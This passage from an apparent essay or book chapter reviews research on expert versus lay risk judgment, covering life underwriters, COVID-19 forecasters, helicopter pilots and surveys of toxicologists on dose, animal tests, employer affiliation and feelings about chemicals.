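Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking for the chance of a particular event within a particular period. Even then, people may not report what they expect to happen. Kahan thinks that people judging a risk may give whatever answer best expresses their view of the activity.

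## Are experts more accurate than the public?

To find out whether experts judge risks more accurately than the public, researchers have to ask both groups questions with known answers. For a long time hardly anyone did this. Rowe and Wright reviewed nine studies of expert and lay risk judgments in 2001 and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than the public, or even differently.

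### What the nine studies compared

One of the nine was the survey in which 15 American risk assessors ranked nuclear power twentieth. The experts in the other eight were toxicologists (in two studies), nuclear scientists, aquatic scientists, computer scientists, scientists in general, safety managers in North Sea oil and gas, and analysts who rate countries for political risk. Most of these experts rated risks lower than laypeople did. But the oil and gas managers judged the hazards of their industry much as the public did, and undergraduates' ratings of countries closely matched the analysts'.

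The 15 risk assessors don't fit the general pattern either. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, note that these experts scored 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than the lay groups did. Participants scored each hazard relative to the one they thought safest, and the experts used a much wider range of numbers, so most of their scores came out higher. They probably weren't more alarmed than the lay groups.

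Of the nine surveys, only this one had true values, annual deaths, to check people's estimates against. In the other eight, researchers could show whether experts and laypeople disagreed, but not who was closer to the truth. Even this one comparison gave the experts an advantage, because laypeople may not have taken "risk" to mean deaths.

Rowe and Wright also complained that none of the nine research teams had matched their experts and laypeople on age, sex, education, social class or culture, all of which are related to risk judgments. Several teams published few or no details about their participants. Thomson and colleagues give a later example, the millennium-bug study, in which the experts were more often men and were ten years younger on average (38 against 48). Of the experts, 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 41 percent of the laypeople.

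A difference in sex ratio alone can make experts seem calmer than the public. Suppose men rate a hazard at 40 out of 100 and women rate it at 50, whatever they know about it. An expert group that is 93 percent male would average 40.7, and a public group that is 63 percent male would average 43.7. The experts would seem three points calmer even though their expertise had no effect. But computer experts at the time were mostly young, educated men, so a sample balanced by age and sex would not have represented them.

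The review's conclusion that there is "little evidence" of a difference between experts and the public is surprising, since seven of its nine studies reported one. The conclusion makes sense only if the reported differences could have come from the experts' age, sex or schooling, and the review doesn't show that they did. Its conclusion about accuracy is easier to accept, because the evidence was one survey of 15 people.

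### Underwriters against students

In 1978 the psychologist James Shanteau commented on the study in which people had guessed how many Americans die of botulism and heart disease. He suggested giving the same kind of task to people who deal with deaths professionally, such as life insurance analysts. Wright and colleagues did this in 2002, comparing life underwriters with university students. The underwriters were a larger and more uniform group than the 15 risk assessors, and the questions were closer to their daily work.

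Participants judged two likelihoods for each of a set of potentially lethal events. The marginal likelihood is the chance of dying from a condition at all, and the conditional likelihood is the chance of dying from it once you have it. If 1 person in 1,000 catches a disease each year and it kills 1 in 5 of those who catch it, the conditional likelihood is 1 in 5 and the marginal likelihood is 1 in 5,000. The two can differ greatly, as with rabies, which kills almost everyone who develops it but causes almost no deaths in most rich countries. Participants estimated both likelihoods directly, then compared events in pairs, saying which was more deadly and by how many times.

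Both groups ranked the events in roughly the right order. Both also overestimated the likelihoods, and when they compared pairs, both underestimated how many times deadlier one event was than another. The underwriters were significantly better at judging these ratios, but the differences were small. The students did no worse than the underwriters on the direct estimates, even for the conditional likelihoods, a question that the chief underwriter had said captured the essence of his everyday work.

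People can rank risks well and still be very wrong about their size. Suppose four illnesses kill 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 people a year, and two people estimate each death toll.

| Illness | True deaths | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 200 | 120 |
| C | 200 | 2,000 | 240 |
| D | 2,000 | 20,000 | 480 |

Both people have the order right. The first also has the ratios right, but every estimate is ten times too high. The second person's estimates span too narrow a range. The estimate for A is 30 times too high and the estimate for D is about four times too low, so D appears to kill 8 times as many people as A when it kills 1,000 times as many.

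Such errors matter for some decisions but not others. If a health minister can afford to tackle only one illness, and each would cost the same to tackle, the minister needs to know only their order, and either person would correctly advise choosing D. But suppose a vaccine that costs $1 million a year would prevent every death from B. It would cost $50,000 per life saved, but the first person would think it cost $5,000.

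### Where experts did better

In *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983) asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risks of several diseases. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the physicians were substantially more accurate. This study isn't among the nine that Rowe and Wright reviewed, so the published evidence for expert accuracy in 2001 was a little stronger than their review suggests.

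The physicians' errors also differed from the students', which the researchers attributed to the diseases each group had encountered. In both groups, people gave higher estimates for diseases they had seen more often in other people. A hospital doctor sees many more seriously ill people than a student does, and a different mix of diseases. Clinical experience can therefore distort a doctor's estimate of how often a disease kills, even while it teaches her a great deal about the disease.

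Thomson and colleagues addressed the matching problem by comparing 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, though the pilots were about 11 years older. The pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident correlated on average 0.29 with how often those incidents had happened, while the trainees' ratings correlated -0.04, no better than chance. The pilots were especially good at recognising rare events, giving significantly lower ratings than the trainees to bird strikes, lightning strikes and electrical failures, none of which appeared in the accident record.

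A correlation of 0.29 is still low. One reason is that the pilots gave higher ratings to incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill someone, which is a sensible way to rate risk but lowers the correlation with frequency alone. Another may be that the record contains few incidents. The published percentages fit a total of only 81, including two main rotor blade failures and three tail rotor shaft breakages, so one more blade failure would have made these two types equally common.

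The largest comparison comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public for four forecasts (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. The table gives each group's median answer. "Numerate laypeople" are those who scored in the top quarter on a test of skill with numbers.

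| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were more accurate than the public on every question, and on some by a wide margin. The typical layperson's forecast of infections was off by a factor of about 25, and the typical expert's by a factor of about 3. Three quarters of the experts were men, compared with about half of the public, but the experts' errors were still smaller on all four questions after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Education may explain some of the remaining gap, although the experts were also more accurate than the numerate laypeople.

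The experts' lead was smallest on deaths, the only one of the four outcomes that officials could count directly. The other three are estimates that rely on fatality rates calculated by a team at Imperial College London. Experts who had been following that kind of research had an advantage on these, and some laypeople may have been thinking of the death rate among confirmed cases, which was far higher than the rate among everyone infected. The number of deaths also depended on what governments and the public would do over the next eight months, and expertise in disease or statistics helps less with predicting that.

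The experts were overconfident as well. For each answer, participants gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the truth, so the ranges of well-calibrated people would have contained it about three times out of four. The experts' ranges contained the truth 1.8 times out of four, the numerate laypeople's 0.7 times and the whole public's 0.5 times. Specialists closer to the subject could also do badly. In mid-March 2020, 18 American experts in modelling infectious disease forecast the number of reported US cases for 29 March, less than two weeks ahead. For 15 of them, even the highest figure they gave was below the actual number, 139,061.

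Researchers asked social scientists to forecast how the first year of the same pandemic would change society. Their article, reposted as The Living Library's *The limits of expert judgment*, reports that these experts, by contrast, were generally no more accurate than the public and often did worse than simple statistical models. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, the public had expected psychologists and public health scientists to give the most accurate predictions of the pandemic's effects on social norms and mental well-being.

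### When experience produces skill

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who found experts unimpressive had mostly studied people such as clinical psychologists, who have to predict behaviour, whereas those who admired experts had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the problem doesn't change while someone is working on it. In Shanteau's account, experts do best on tasks that are repetitive and predictable, that can be broken into parts, and that give them feedback. He found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses and physicians were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

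Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying how people such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the situation must contain regular patterns, so that observable signs reliably predict what happens next. Second, the person must be able to learn those patterns through long practice and the quick, clear feedback that Bolger and Wright also thought necessary.

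Patterns can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but wins over time, because the odds are stable and can be learned from experience. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting lacks such patterns. They cite research by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

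People can also fail to learn real patterns from experience. Wright and colleagues describe a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but judged the frequency of certain hands no better than anyone else, apparently because they had no reason to keep track. Feedback can even make people trust a mistaken judgment. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his predictions.

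A weather forecaster meets both conditions. If she gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on only 40 of them, she will know within a few months that her 70 percent is too high. She also has practice in stating probabilities, which most professionals lack. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. Forecasters are less successful at predicting hail.

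Life underwriters probably meet the first condition, since age and illness are related to death in stable ways, but they get little feedback. An applicant they wrongly accept may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Senior staff train juniors by checking whether their judgments match the seniors' own, so a shared mistake can pass from one generation to the next. Wright and colleagues suggest this is why their underwriters were barely more accurate than the students. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they had originally chosen underwriters as promising experts. Shanteau had also listed insurance analysts among the professionals with real expertise. Wright's results and Shanteau's classification could both be right if underwriters are good at comparing applicants but poor at estimating the size of the risk.

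An assessor of reactor meltdowns has much less chance to discover his errors. Suppose he puts the chance of a meltdown at a plant at 1 in 10,000 a year, when it is really 1 in 1,000. The plant would have a 99.6 percent chance of running for 40 years without a meltdown if his estimate were right, and it has a 96 percent chance at the true rate. Forty years without a meltdown would therefore give him almost no evidence that his estimate was ten times too low.

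An expert can learn about rare dangers from smaller events. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, and investigators can study accidents elsewhere. The Turkish pilots learned this way. After each accident, a committee visited the site and divided the blame between pilot, equipment and maintenance in a report that went to every unit.

But a meltdown usually requires several failures together, and errors multiply when an assessor combines their probabilities. If he puts each of three probabilities at half its true value, the result will be an eighth of the true value. In an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, forecasts calculated from separately judged parts were no better calibrated than direct forecasts. The assessor's knowledge of pumps may still help him rank the risks. He can correctly judge that a reactor with two independent backup pumps is safer than one with a single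 pump, even if his estimates of both risks are wrong by a factor of ten.

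## Do toxicologists and laypeople reason differently about chemicals?

Toxicologists get little more feedback on their estimates than people who assess the risk of reactor meltdowns. If a pesticide residue gives someone cancer, the cancer may take decades to appear, and usually nobody can tell it from a cancer with another cause. To estimate the danger to people, toxicologists rely heavily on experiments that expose animals to much larger doses. Slovic worked with the Swedish toxicologist Torbjörn Malmfors and other colleagues to study how toxicologists extrapolate from these experiments to people, and whether laypeople do it differently. Between 1988 and 1994 they surveyed toxicologists in the United States, Canada and Britain.

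In the American survey, 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questionnaire. Neil and colleagues spent almost a year writing and testing the questions, which had to be simple enough for laypeople without seeming crude to toxicologists. They later asked more than 3,000 other Americans some of the same questions.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated and extended the survey in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II* (1995). They wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian toxicologists' society, and 150 replied (31 percent). They compared these replies with telephone interviews of 1,506 members of the public from a year earlier (a 55 percent response rate). For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), they wrote to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and got 312 replies (36 percent), but they didn't survey the British public.

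About two thirds of the Canadian and British toxicologists didn't reply, so the results may not represent the profession. The toxicologists were also better educated than the public and more often men, which is the weakness Rowe and Wright complained of. In Canada, 77 percent were men and 71 percent had a doctorate or medical degree. Education in general probably explains little of the gap, though, because college-educated laypeople in the American survey answered only slightly more like toxicologists than other laypeople did.

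### Dose

The central principle of toxicology is that the dose makes the poison. Any substance can do harm in a large enough amount, so calling a chemical "toxic" means very little without saying how much of it someone takes in.

To test this, the surveys included a question on whether a person exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer will probably get cancer some day. More than 80 percent of the Canadian toxicologists and 91 percent of the British ones said no. Among laypeople, fewer than half of the Portland sample and fewer than a quarter of a national sample said no. According to Slovic, 60 to 75 percent of people across numerous studies accept the idea.

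The question gave no dose, so some laypeople may have pictured a worker breathing in fumes for years. More than a third of people in rich countries get cancer at some point anyway, which makes "will probably get cancer some day" less absurd than it looks. But toxicologists saw the same wording and mostly rejected the statement. Neil and colleagues think many laypeople treat a carcinogen (a substance that can cause cancer) as a contaminant, something that does harm on contact, however small the amount.

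Laypeople understand dose in some settings. They recognised its importance for prescription drugs, which most people have taken and know they can overdose on. They also did better when a question stated the risk as a number. About 70 percent agreed that a 1 in 10 million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical is too small to worry about. Many people evidently accept that a small enough chance of cancer doesn't matter, but don't realise that a small exposure to a carcinogen may carry a chance that small.

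Many toxicologists think that even small doses of some carcinogens can cause tumours. Genotoxic carcinogens damage DNA directly, and in principle a single damaged cell can grow into a tumour. Other carcinogens act indirectly, for example by injuring tissue so that its cells keep dividing. The British survey asked toxicologists whether there is a threshold dose below which carcinogens cause no tumours. For the indirect kind, 76 percent said there was, but for genotoxic carcinogens 32 percent said there was and 59 percent said there was not.

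Most British toxicologists agreed with the public that, for some chemicals, any exposure carries some risk, but they disagreed about how much. Suppose that drinking 1,000 units of a genotoxic carcinogen over a lifetime gives a person a 1 in 10 chance of cancer. A toxicologist who assumes that there is no threshold and that risk is proportional to dose would put the chance from one unit at 1 in 10,000, while one who believes in a threshold may put it at zero. Neither would say that someone who drinks one unit will "probably" get cancer.

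Some toxicologists would still rather avoid very small exposures. About 19 percent of the Canadian toxicologists said they wouldn't drink their tap water if it contained even a tiny amount of a carcinogen, and 28 percent of the British ones said the same about an amount below the level that concerns regulators. Nearly a third of the Canadians said they try hard to avoid chemicals in daily life, which surprised the researchers. These answers needn't conflict with the toxicologists' beliefs about dose, since someone can think a risk is minute and still prefer to avoid it.

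A larger American survey supports the result on dose. Researchers at George Mason University contacted 3,562 members of the Society of Toxicology for STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), and 937 answered every question. Only 18 percent thought that any level of exposure to a harmful chemical was unacceptable, and 6 percent thought that any detectable amount of a chemical in the body showed a health risk. Nine percent saw a high risk in current exposure to bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics that American makers of baby bottles had recently stopped using. Yet 55 percent considered pesticides a significant health risk. The report opens by mocking alarm in the media, so its emphasis calls for some caution, but the answers on dose are consistent with the earlier surveys.

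Attention to dose can't fully explain why toxicologists rate risks lower than the public does. For 36 of 38 hazards, laypeople in Canada were more likely than toxicologists to give a "high risk" rating, and the hazards included crime, AIDS and power lines as well as chemicals. The toxicologists seem to have been less worried in general, or less willing to use the top of the scale.

Experts can rate hazards lower than the public does and still rank them in a similar order. *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2004 survey in which 50 toxicologists and 75 physicians rated 30 health hazards. The experts' average rating was 2.68 on a four-point scale and the public's was 3.02, but the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.74.

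### From animals to people

In the American survey, toxicologists had no more confidence than the public in using animals to predict effects on people, which surprised the researchers. The Canadian survey included two statements about such predictions, and the table gives the percentage who agreed with each.

| Statement | Toxicologists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 66 | 60 |
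| If a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans | 51 | 82 |

Toxicologists and the public gave similar answers about whether animal tests in general predict harm to people. When a test had found cancer, the public became more willing to apply the result to people, and toxicologists became less willing. At least 22 percent of the public must have accepted the inference about cancer while doubting, or having no opinion on, the general claim. Those answers can be consistent. Someone might think that animals often tolerate chemicals that hurt people, so a test that finds no harm proves little, but that a chemical that gives rats cancer is probably bad for people too.

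Toxicologists tend to think the errors are in the opposite direction. In the British survey, 86 percent agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risks to humans because some of the effects occur only at high doses. If a rat receives enough of a chemical to injure its liver every day for two years, the injury may cause tumours, but a person who takes in a trace of the same chemical never suffers that injury. A toxicologist can therefore trust animal studies as a guide to poisoning in general and still doubt that a positive cancer test in animals means much for people.

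Training doesn't make toxicologists agree, however. About half of the Canadian toxicologists accepted the inference from animal to human cancer, and the rest rejected it or were unsure. British toxicologists were more sceptical. Only 48 percent thought animals' reactions were reliable predictors, 35 percent accepted the inference to human cancer, and 30 percent thought animal studies could accurately show how much of a chemical it takes to harm a person. Many toxicologists therefore doubted their field's main method, which regulators depend on. Slovic and colleagues remarked that the studies are effective at frightening the public but don't convince scientists.

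The British toxicologists had a low opinion of animal tests, but two thirds of them thought experts could make reasonably accurate estimates of the health risks from chemicals in the environment. The researchers couldn't explain how these views fitted together. Part of the explanation may be that experts can use evidence from people, as they do for smoking and asbestos, although 60 percent of the same toxicologists thought studies of disease in human populations also overestimate cancer risks. Only 43 percent of the Canadian toxicologists were similarly confident, but their questionnaire asked about "accurate" rather than "reasonably accurate" estimates.

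### Reading the same results

The Canadian and British questionnaires also included a summary of real experiments on "Chemical B", to show how toxicologists judge a particular chemical and not just animal tests in general. Chemical B was bromoethane, which is used to make other chemicals. The US National Toxicology Program, which tests chemicals for the American government, had run separate two-year studies of it on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. In each study, groups of about 50 animals breathed air containing 0, 100, 200 or 400 parts per million of bromoethane.

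An official panel had sorted the results into categories such as "clear evidence", "some evidence" and "equivocal evidence" that the chemical causes cancer. Respondents saw the category definitions and classified the four studies themselves. Only eight toxicologists in each country matched the panel on all four.

Toxicologists agreed with the panel less often when the evidence from mice was weaker. Among female mice, the number with uterine tumours rose from 0 out of 50 with no exposure to 27 out of 48 at the highest dose. The panel called this clear evidence, and 56 percent of the Canadian and 71 percent of the British toxicologists agreed. Among male mice, the number with lung tumours rose from 7 out of 50 to 15 out of 50, a borderline statistically significant difference. The panel called this equivocal evidence. Only about a quarter of toxicologists in either country agreed, and around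 60 percent saw "some" or "clear" evidence, so most of those who disagreed saw stronger evidence of harm than the panel did.

It is less damning than it sounds that only eight of the 312 respondents matched the panel on all four studies. Someone with an even chance of matching it on each study, independently of the others, would match it on all four only about 6 percent of the time. Two toxicologists can agree that a study shows a hint of danger and still put it in neighbouring categories. The researchers had also picked Chemical B because its results were hard to interpret, and the respondents had to work from a one-page table. Still, toxicologists have to judge hard cases, and public disputes are rarely about easy ones.

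Respondents were no closer to agreement on which exposures were acceptable. One part per billion of Chemical B in indoor air is a hundred-thousandth of the lowest dose the animals received. About half of respondents in each country said this level was acceptable, roughly a quarter said it wasn't, and another quarter had no opinion. A second chemical, "Compound E", is a contaminant in the rubber teats of baby bottles. Most toxicologists judged its toxicity low or moderate, yet 49 percent of the Canadians and 67 percent of the British wouldn't accept it in the teats. How much risk to accept for a baby is partly a question of values rather than toxicology.

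### Attitudes, worldviews and sex

The Canadian researchers also examined what distinguished worried toxicologists from calm ones. They averaged each person's ratings of the 38 hazards into a single score, then correlated that score with agreement with each of the 26 statements that both toxicologists and the public had responded to. Among toxicologists, for example, higher scores went with agreeing that most chemicals cause cancer (a correlation of 0.44) and that people in authority tend to abuse their power (0.25).

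The same calculation for the public produced a second list of 26 correlations, which correlated with the first at 0.84. A toxicologist who worried more than other toxicologists therefore tended to hold the same attitudes as a layperson who worried more than other laypeople, even though toxicologists as a group were much less worried. Either expertise lowered toxicologists' ratings or the field attracted people who already gave low ones, but worry was still linked to attitudes such as distrust of authority.

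This doesn't show that the attitudes caused the worry. A person who has studied the evidence and found chemicals dangerous has good reason to deny that they are well regulated. Some people may also give higher ratings whatever they are rating, which could explain part of the link. Toxicologists who gave nuclear power a high rating also tended to give street drugs a high rating (a correlation of 0.32).

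In a stricter check, toxicologists' attitudes correlated weakly with how they read the same results for Chemical B. Canadian toxicologists with higher average risk ratings were more likely to think it probably causes cancer in people (a correlation of 0.19) and less likely to accept it in indoor air (-0.24). The second correlation accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in their answers about indoor air. Among British toxicologists, the correlations were 0.14 and -0.13, each accounting for about 2 percent.

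The researchers also added up each Canadian's readings of the four animal studies and looked for predictors of a tendency to see strong evidence of cancer. The four they found were judging Compound E to be risky, seeing a high risk in nuclear power, being a woman, and disagreeing that people in authority abuse their power. Together these accounted for 16 percent of the variation.

There are reasons to doubt these four. The researchers searched through nearly 70 ratings and statements, and three or four of these could be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. Also, toxicologists who distrusted authority gave higher risk ratings overall, but those who trusted it saw more evidence of cancer in the animal studies. If distrust made toxicologists exaggerate dangers, it should have done so in both cases.

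In the British survey, which had twice as many respondents, neither sex nor any worldview is among the characteristics associated with seeing strong evidence. Toxicologists saw somewhat more of it if they had more years of experimental work (0.19), often worked with animals (0.16), or trusted studies of this type (0.28). These are all professional differences. The claim that worldview and sex affect how toxicologists read data therefore rests mainly on one Canadian analysis of 150 people.

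The evidence that women and men rate hazards differently is stronger. In Britain, women were more likely than men to see a moderate or high risk in 27 of 29 hazards, with the largest gaps for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. In Canada, the gaps were largest for asbestos and breast implants, though only 33 of the toxicologists were women. British men were also more likely to believe in threshold doses, so the sexes differed on at least one technical question. But when Krewski and colleagues surveyed Canadian toxicologists and physicians in 2004, men and women gave almost identical average ratings, at 2.71 and 2.67.

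### Industry, government and universities

All three surveys asked toxicologists whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause cancer in humans. The table shows the percentage who agreed, by employer.

| Survey | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 53 | 49 |
| Canada | 42 | 56 | 58 |
| Britain | 30 | 35 | 39 |

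In all three countries, toxicologists in industry were the least willing to make the inference. The gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the American survey, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 20 points for the Canadian gap and 13 for the British one, so either gap alone could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to produce a gap in the same direction in all three surveys.

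In Canada, 68 percent of toxicologists in industry trusted animals as predictors in general, almost the same as in universities (72 percent). In Britain, those in industry were more trusting than academics, by 52 percent to 37. Their scepticism about tests that had found cancer therefore didn't come simply from thinking rats were a poor guide to people. British academics gave about the same answer whether or not a test had found cancer, while agreement among British toxicologists in industry fell by 22 points when it had.

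This selective doubt could arise because employers influence their scientists, since a company loses money when its product fails a cancer test but not when it passes. It could also arise because people who run many product tests have seen high doses produce misleading tumours. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations. Neil and colleagues called the American result an "affiliation bias", but the later papers mostly use the more neutral "affiliation effect" and include the warning that toxicologists with different employers also differ in many other ways. Canadian academics did more research and less risk assessment than the others, while toxicologists in industry did more product testing and worked more often with human subjects. Slovic and colleagues wrote that separating the causes would take research designed for that purpose.

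Loyalty to an employer doesn't fully explain the British ratings of individual hazards. Academics were at least 15 points more likely than toxicologists in industry to see a moderate or high risk in six hazards. Four were prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work and nuclear reactors, in all of which some industry has a stake. But the other two were alcohol and suntanning, and a chemical company has no obvious reason to want its toxicologists to play down the risk of suntanning.

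The difference in the share of women is too small to account for the gap between toxicologists in universities and those in industry. Women made up 38 percent of the academics and 23 percent of those in industry, and they rated alcohol, suntanning and reactors as considerably riskier than men did. But even if women had been 25 points more likely than men to see a serious risk in a hazard, that 15-point difference would produce a gap of only about 4 points between the two groups.

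Profession also makes a difference. In the survey by Krewski and colleagues, physicians rated vaccines, medical X-rays and blood transfusions as less risky than toxicologists did, while toxicologists rated pesticides and genetically modified food as less risky than physicians did. Each group was less worried about things its own profession uses or tests. As with Sjöberg's nuclear specialists, either responsibility or knowledge could explain this, but neither explains the toxicologists' greater concern about stress. The physicians may also be unrepresentative, since only 75 of the 1,500 who were sent questionnaires replied.

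Toxicologists evidently expect affiliation to affect how people present chemical risks, though they are more suspicious of campaigners than of companies. In the STATS survey, 96 percent of those who rated Greenpeace thought it overstated the risks, and 57 percent of those who rated the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, thought it understated them. Nearly half of all respondents thought the media paid too little attention to studies by scientists in the private sector, while 68 percent thought they paid too much to studies by scientists working with environmental groups.

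### Feelings about chemicals

In the British survey, 91 percent of toxicologists agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgments. Slovic, Malmfors, Donald MacGregor and Iain Purchase later tested whether members of the same society kept feelings out of their own risk judgments.

Researchers gave toxicologists a list of 30 chemicals and other substances, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, and asked them to rate each one quickly and intuitively from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, defined as less than a hundredth of the exposure at which a regulator would begin to be concerned. The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's ratings and judged risks across the 30 items.

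Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 had a negative correlation, meaning that they judged the substances they liked less to be riskier. The median correlation was -0.50. One might expect little or no correlation, because at such low exposures a toxicologist might judge all 30 risks as close to zero, whatever they felt about the substances.

Slovic has long argued that people ignore dose when a chemical arouses strong feelings, and this result suggests that toxicologists do too, though to a lesser degree. But toxicologists know that benzene causes leukaemia, so their dislike of it differs from a layperson's dislike of a chemical with a frightening name. Their quick rating of "bad" may summarise what they have learned, in which case the correlation would show only that two judgments based on the same knowledge agree.

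That defence is weaker than it appears, because the exposures in the question were already scaled to how poisonous each substance is. Suppose a regulator starts to worry about one chemical at 10 units a day and about another, a thousand times less potent, at 10,000 units. The toxicologists had to imagine exposures below a hundredth of those levels, which means less than 0.1 units of the potent chemical and less than 100 units of the weak one. The first chemical's greater potency is no reason to think its exposure is riskier, since that exposure is a thousand times smaller.

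A toxicologist's beliefs about thresholds could still justify some of the correlation. Most British toxicologists thought there was no safe dose of a genotoxic carcinogen. If a regulator becomes concerned at the exposure that gives people a 1 in a million chance of cancer, a hundredth of that exposure would still give them a 1 in 100 million chance. For a chemical with a threshold, the chance would be zero. Someone who disliked genotoxic carcinogens and judged them slightly riskier than chemicals with thresholds at these doses would be ranking the risks correctly.

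The difference between 1 in 100 million and zero is far too small to matter, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of differences. If a toxicologist gave every liked substance the lowest possible rating and every disliked one the next lowest, liking and rated risk would have a strong negative correlation, even though the toxicologist thought none of the substances posed a serious risk. However, the researchers describe the judged risks of strongly disliked substances as high, and knowledge of thresholds can't justify a high rating at a hundredth of the regulator's level.

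Another result favours the view that feeling partly shaped the toxicologists' judgments of risk. In a separate task, the same toxicologists tended to judge beneficial things as less risky, as people using the affect heuristic do. Those who did this most also tended to have the strongest link between feeling and judged risk.

Feeling probably influenced these judgments, but the size of the influence is unknown. A correlation of -0.50 leaves three quarters of the variation in a typical toxicologist's risk judgments unexplained, and some of the remaining quarter must reflect knowledge. Asking for the good-or-bad ratings first may also have encouraged people to make their later answers match. Researchers could test this better with an experiment like that of Finucane and colleagues. They could give two groups of toxicologists identical toxicity data on an unfamiliar chemical and tell only one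 group that it is used in a valuable medicine. If that group judged a trace of the chemical to be safer, knowledge of toxicity couldn't explain the difference.

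## Do employer, politics, discipline and sex affect scientists' judgments?

Toxicologists in industry were less willing than those in universities to infer human cancer from animal tests. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, analysed a survey of 1,011 American scientists and engineers. Those in universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than did business consultants and those in federal organisations or private research laboratories.

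Field mattered too. Life scientists saw more nuclear risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. The difference between employers didn't depend on field, so the fact that universities employ more biologists doesn't fully explain it.

Differences in knowledge could explain some of the gap between fields, but they don't show which field was right. A biologist may know more about what radiation does to cells, and an engineer more about how well a steel cask holds waste.

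### Politics and nuclear waste

*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, appears to describe the same survey. The scientists all belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and lived in Colorado or New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. About two thirds of those contacted replied. Only 28 percent thought that transporting nuclear waste posed "extreme" risk or "a lot of" risk, compared with 65 percent of the public in the two states and 71 percent of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. But the share among state legislators was similar to the scientists', at 27 percent, so people could evidently reach this view without a career in science.

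In the same survey, scientists saw less risk in nuclear waste if they were older, scored higher on a short test about radiation, or trusted spokespeople for nuclear plants. Left-right politics had no detectable effect on scientists' ratings once the researchers took other beliefs into account. Of the five groups they surveyed, politics mattered only among legislators.

That analysis may understate the effect of politics. The strongest predictors of a scientist's rating were whether they thought existing technology could make the waste acceptably safe and whether they saw stopping its production as the only solution. These beliefs are hard to distinguish from an opinion about the risk itself. If conservative scientists see less risk because they have more confidence in technology, comparing only scientists with equal confidence will hide the effect of their conservatism.

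Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, had given politics a much larger role. They proposed that certain elite groups' worries about new technologies were partly a stand-in for criticism of American society. They drew on studies of various leadership groups to argue that ideology affects how people judge nuclear risk. They also argued that journalists' ideology influenced their coverage of nuclear energy, and that this coverage helped mislead the public about what scientists thought.

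As with the toxicologists who distrusted authority, a link between ideology and worry doesn't show which came first. The argument also gives no reason to trust one side's estimates over the other's, because if worry can be a surrogate for criticism, calm can equally be a surrogate for approval.

### Radiation at low doses

Ionising radiation causes cancer at high doses, but the evidence on very low doses is inconclusive, so scientists have to extrapolate. In *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) asked scientists to choose between three models of what low doses do.

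Two of these models, the linear no-threshold model and the threshold model, match the opposing views toxicologists hold on genotoxic carcinogens. Under the supralinear model, low doses do more harm than they would if harm were proportional to dose. If 1,000 units cause 100 extra cancers among 10,000 people, 10 units would cause one extra cancer under the linear model, roughly none under the threshold model and perhaps five under the supralinear model.

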